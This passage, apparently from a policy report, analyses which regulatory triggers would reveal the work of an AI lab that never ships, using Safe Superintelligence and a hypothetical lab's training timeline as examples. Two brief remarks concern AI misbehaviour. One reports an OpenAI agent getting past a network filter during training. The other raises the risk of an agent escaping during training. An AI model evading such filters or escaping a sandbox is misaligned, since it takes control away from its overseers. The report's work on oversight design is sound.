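| Saved checkpoint | Very little | The checkpoint and a transcript to show how far training had got |
| Pretraining loss | Nothing directly | The probabilities that the checkpoint gives to a secret text |
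| Capability milestone | Nothing, unless the model acts outside the lab | Test results, or access to the model |
| First internal use | At most, that chips are running some model | Which model it is, who uses it and what it can reach |
| Fixed date | That the test is due | Whether the developer has presented all its models |

Outsiders can't measure much besides compute, and for that they can only set an upper limit on how much a lab could have used. That limit is enough to decide which labs to ask about. If a lab had enough chips to cross the threshold several times over but reported no training runs, officials could demand its job records.

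Lifland argues that even a rule on internal use, which governs who may use a model and when, would require compute records. To check that a company was observing a waiting period, an auditor would have to confirm that none of its internal jobs used the restricted model. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company was not doing its research with the version it sold to customers or with another company's model.

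## What each trigger would reveal about a lab that never ships

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known company trying to build advanced AI without selling anything along the way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Few of the triggers now in law would reveal to a government what the company had built.

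### The plan, the money and the chips

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than people. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also pledged to avoid the distraction of "product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). They did not explain how they would measure capabilities or safety, so outsiders cannot check whether safety is ahead.

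Investors have given SSI a lot of money on these terms. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, the second time at a $32 billion valuation, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Alphabet and Nvidia were among its backers by then (Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a further investment and gave SSI access to Vera Rubin, its newest AI hardware. Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters put the investment at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. The three rounds total about $8 billion, enough to pay for more than 90 training runs like the example lab's at $86 million each.

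The Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power by "an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. But neither company disclosed the number of chips (Hemmadi, 2026, *Nvidia backs Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence with chips and money*), and nobody has published how much computing power SSI had before the deal. SSI's early work reportedly relied heavily on Google's chips (FutureSearch), so Google and Nvidia probably know more than any government about how large a model SSI could train.

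FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. That would power about 207,000 of the example lab's chips at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. Those chips could perform 10^25 operations in a day and a half and 10^26 in two weeks.

### Sutskever's doubts about releasing nothing

On 25 November 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever replied "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of the market, where companies join a "rat race" and face difficult trade-offs, but he gave two reasons SSI might change its plan. Superintelligence could take a long time, and he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, because he argued that reading an essay about a powerful AI does not compare with watching one work.

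Over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, and he said cautiously that this might affect SSI's plans. He thought that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it in stages, though what it would release first was an open question.

A release trigger would eventually apply to SSI, but the first model it covered might be the product of many years of unseen work. Testers would have no earlier SSI model to compare it with, and under the American order of June 2026 they would have at most 30 days with it before trusted partners received it.

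Sutskever described superintelligence as something like a very bright student that would keep learning after it started work, rather than a system that already knows how to do every job. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years.

### What is known about SSI now, and what is guesswork

By 14 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). It had posted nothing on its updates page since the Nvidia deal. SSI has no publicly known safety policy, and it is not among the five companies whose testing agreements with CAISI are public. It may have a private policy or private contacts with officials.

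Nvidia has seen more because it obtained "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, according to the NVIDIA announcement. Seetharaman's sources said the deal came together within weeks. Nvidia's praise for the research is weak evidence of its quality because Nvidia both invests in SSI and supplies it.

Sutskever is also one of the named commenters on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. That suggests some sympathy for a government role but does not commit SSI to giving testers access to a model.

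Most other information about SSI is rumour. In August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) added claims from unnamed experts that the model could update its own weights while reading a document. No launch followed. Such updating would fit Sutskever's interest in continual learning, but nobody has produced evidence that the model can do it.

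Forecasts are also guesses, though more careful ones. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. It expects the company to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031 and outsiders to find out through leaks and expert assessment. The forecaster admits to struggling to make predictions about such a secretive company.

### The example lab on one timeline

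The example lab trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, using about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, and then keeps it for its own research. Suppose the lab starts on 10 January (day 0), reports honestly, and is subject to every rule discussed so far, including those that nobody has enacted. The table lists the triggers in the order they fire.

| Trigger | Does it fire, and when? | What the government learns | What stays hidden |
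|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (hypothetical rule) | Yes. Notice before day 0, tests due on days 21, 32 and 52 | That a strong model is coming, then what three checkpoints can do | What reinforcement learning adds after day 60 |
| EU threshold of 10^25 operations | Yes. Notice due by day 4, crossing on day 14.5 | An estimate of training compute and how the lab made it | The model's abilities, unless the AI Office asks |
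| Checkpoint saved at 10^25 operations (hypothetical rule) | Yes. Day 14.5, with results around day 30 | What an early version can do | What five-sixths of the training adds |
| Capability milestone in the lab's own policy | Only if the lab has a policy and tests itself. In the earlier example, an alert on day 29 | Whatever the lab has promised to report, perhaps nothing | Any ability the lab did not test for |
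| Fixed date, once a quarter (hypothetical rule) | Yes. Day 81, then day 172 | What the models present on those days can do | Models that the lab creates and deletes between visits |
| First internal use, defined as access to the lab's main code (hypothetical rule) | Yes. Day 84 | What a nearly finished model can do | Lighter use since day 62, and later changes to the model |
| Cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second (proposed in 2024, never final) | No. The peak is 2 × 10^19 | Nothing | The size of the cluster |
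| California and New York threshold of 10^26 operations | No. The run stops at 62% of it | Nothing | The training run |
| Revenue above $500 million | No. The lab sells nothing | Nothing | The lab's own view of the risks |
| Planned release | No | Nothing | The finished model |

Without the hypothetical rules, governments would learn very little of this. Of the triggers now in force, only the EU threshold could require the lab to report, and a lab with nothing on the EU market can argue that the Act does not apply to it. SSI would be well placed to argue this, since its offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. An American lab the size of the one in the example could train its model and use it for years without telling any government.

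A larger run would change little in the United States. If the lab kept training until day 145, it would reach 10^26 operations and come under California's SB 53. But it would still have no revenue and no release date, so its main duty to the state would be to report serious incidents, which the act defines narrowly.

Officials would also have less informal influence over such a lab. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that officials had directed Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before they asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Both companies had launches to protect. If a lab planned no launch, officials would need another source of pressure, perhaps through its chip suppliers.

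With all the hypothetical rules in force, a government would know about the model before training began, see the first test results around day 30 and examine a nearly finished version on day 81. After day 84, however, testers would return only on scheduled dates until the lab trained another model or gave this one new capabilities.

That gap becomes more serious if the model keeps learning, as Sutskever hopes his will. Suppose the lab sets aside 1% of its cluster to train the model on what happens in its daily work. Total training compute would take another 15 years to reach 10^26 operations, but the weights would change every day. By the autumn, the lab would be using a different model from the one tested on day 84. Quarterly visits suit this case best, because testers can compare each set of scores with the last.

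The definition of internal use also needs care at a small company. A rule that applies once more than 50 employees use a model may be reasonable for OpenAI or Google, but it might never apply at SSI, because FutureSearch puts the company's entire staff at roughly 50.

### If the lab advances through small experiments

Sutskever thinks good research needs much less computing power than the largest companies have. He reminded Patel that AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the modern boom in neural networks, needed only two graphics chips. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He added that SSI's rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their lead in research computing is smaller than their lead in funding. Patel answered that OpenAI was thought to spend $5–6 billion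 a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised by then.

Suppose the example lab divides its cluster into 100 groups of 200 chips, runs one 30-day experiment on each group, and does this three times. After 90 days it has used the same 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but in 300 experiments of about 2 × 10^23 each. It then combines its best ideas in a final run of 5 × 10^24 operations, which takes the whole cluster about a week. If its methods are 20 times as efficient as those of its rivals, the resulting model matches one that would take them 10^26 operations. A twentyfold lead would be remarkable for a single lab, although the whole field gains that much in about 20 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

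This lab never crosses a compute threshold. The 300 experiments only added to the staff's knowledge, so under EU rules they do not count towards the final model, which is at half the threshold. A rule requiring a checkpoint at 10^25 operations would never apply either.

Pretraining loss could be a better trigger here because it falls when methods improve. The lab might expect the final run to end below 0.70, and its trial runs would probably show the improvement weeks earlier. But this trigger works only if the lab still trains its models to predict text. Sutskever believes current models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he is looking for a different principle of learning. A system based on such a principle might have no loss that testers could compare with other labs' losses.

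Two triggers do not depend on how the lab builds its model. The first, a test before the model gets access to the main code, would come at the right time. The second, a threshold for the whole cluster's speed, would apply from the day the lab assembled its hardware if the threshold were low enough. A threshold of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the figure proposed in 2024, would cover this lab however it divided its chips.

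A lab that runs small experiments may also scale up later. Sutskever accepted that more computing power helps a company trying to build the very best system, and he justified the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Such a lab could therefore end with a very large training run that crosses every compute threshold, but officials would get notice only after the lab had made its main discoveries.

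### If the lab advances through reinforcement learning

In the same interview, Sutskever said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he was only repeating what people write on Twitter. He said reinforcement learning uses so much because a model can take thousands of steps on one problem and learn relatively little from the final score.

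Suppose the example lab spends 10 days on pretraining and 80 on reinforcement learning. On the loss curve used earlier, the model's log-perplexity is about 0.78 when pretraining ends. This is worse than the 0.76 of the best model the government has already tested, so the loss trigger doesn't require a test. Reinforcement learning then makes the model far more capable, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, but the lab has no new pretraining loss to report.

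A compute threshold works well for this lab as long as the count includes reinforcement learning, as it does in the EU and California. The lab crosses 10^25 operations on day 14.5, as before. If its chips run at only 20% utilisation during reinforcement learning, the lab crosses on day 19 and finishes at about 3.5 × 10^25. In both cases it knows from its plans that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is still due by day 4.

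The result changes if the lab starts from another company's open-weight model, because of the EU's one-third rule for modified models. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the lab could run reinforcement learning on its whole cluster for 29 days before it used a third of that amount. OpenAI gained a lot from reinforcement learning on a single base model, so a month of it could make the open-weight model much more capable.

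Checkpoint tests would be more informative than usual. If the government required a test after every 10^25 operations, the tests would fall on about days 14, 29, 43, 58, 72 and 87, all during reinforcement learning. By then the model could follow instructions and use tools, so testers could allow a smaller margin for later training than they would with a model that had only been pretrained.

But the model would also be acting through tools from day 10, long before any employee used it for real work. The OpenAI agent that got past a network filter in September 2026 was at this stage. If a lab relies on reinforcement learning, the government would need notice before the model first acts through tools in training, and it would need to examine the sandbox as well as the model.

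### Triggers that cover each other's gaps

A compute threshold and a loss threshold are useful together if crossing either one triggers a test. The loss threshold can catch a lab with very efficient methods, and the compute threshold catches a lab that relies on reinforcement learning. A lab could still avoid crossing either one. With 6 × 10^24 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, it would stay under the EU threshold, and its model's loss would be about 0.79. The model might still be dangerous if the lab's reinforcement learning was unusually good.

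First internal use covers that case, since the trigger applies however the lab trained the model. But officials may never hear about the use. A compute threshold helps because the example lab would have to announce its run by day 4, which is 80 days before it wanted to give the model access to its main code. Officials could hire specialists and prepare tests in that time. If the lab then stayed silent for months after the planned end of training, officials would have good reason to ask what it was doing with the model.

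It is even more important to combine capability milestones with fixed dates. A milestone has no effect at a lab that does not test its own models. A government visit on a fixed date provides the test, but without a milestone, nobody has agreed in advance what happens if the model does well. SSI has no known policy, so the government would have to write the milestones.

Quarterly visits also require a list of labs to visit. Officials could compile it using a threshold for cluster speed, since they can estimate a lab's hardware from outside. Some clusters above the threshold would have other uses, so officials should inquire before testing.

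Other combinations of triggers would reveal nothing more about a lab that never ships. California and New York impose their heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue test, so a lab that sold nothing would escape those duties even if it trained a model ten times as large as the example lab's. Deadlines set 30 or 45 days before a release would not apply to such a lab either, whatever else a legislature added to the rules.

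### The case for leaving such labs alone

A government could instead leave an early-stage lab alone until one of its models shows a dangerous ability, and there are good reasons to consider this. The lab has no customers whom a faulty model could harm. At a company of 50, two weeks of testing would occupy many of the people who understand the model. If Sutskever is right that his kind of superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away, a model tested today might be weaker than those anyone can buy. An agency with $10 million a year would probably learn more from another week of testing at Anthropic or OpenAI.

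The lab also has more to lose from a leak than a company with an established product. Sutskever told Patel he had ideas about how machines could learn as well as people do, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. A tester who saw those ideas might later work for a rival. If SSI's founders are right that freedom from commercial pressure makes their work safer, a government could also do harm by pushing them towards early demonstrations.

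These are strong arguments against frequent full tests, but they do not justify complete exemption. Until someone tests for a dangerous ability, a lab that publishes nothing will not show it to outsiders and may not know about it either. Sutskever's case for gradual release also supports testing, because he thinks that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. Officials who have only the lab's assurances would find it even harder.

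Having no customers also doesn't remove the risk of theft, or of an agent escaping during training. The lab may also be under more pressure than its founders hoped. Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

A lab can also stop being "early-stage" very quickly. SSI arranged a tenfold increase in computing power within weeks. With ten times as many chips, the example lab could do the work of its 90-day run in nine days. If officials waited for a sign of danger before making any arrangements, they could easily still be negotiating access when the model was finished.

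The worry about leaks is reasonable, but SSI has already shown its research to Nvidia, which sells chips to its rivals. Government testers could work with less information. They could find out whether a model can break into a computer network by giving it tasks and looking at the results, without the lab revealing its training method. They would need to know more about the method only if they had to forecast what further training would add.

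Amodei's proposed exemption for small companies not yet near the frontier works for a company whose models outsiders can try. But public guesses about when SSI would have a strong model have ranged from August 2026 to April 2031, and officials have no better information unless the company has given it to them privately.

Exempting labs whose clusters fall below a certain speed would be more practical. Other labs would send a short notice before each large run and let testers run automated tasks every quarter, with a full evaluation only if the scores reached an alert level. The computing for these tasks would cost little compared with the $960,000 a day that the example lab spends on its chips. If its model worked on 1,000 tasks and wrote 10 million tokens on each, the whole cluster would need about eight minutes at its training speed, at a cost of roughly $5,600. The real cost might be several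 times higher because generating text is less efficient than training.
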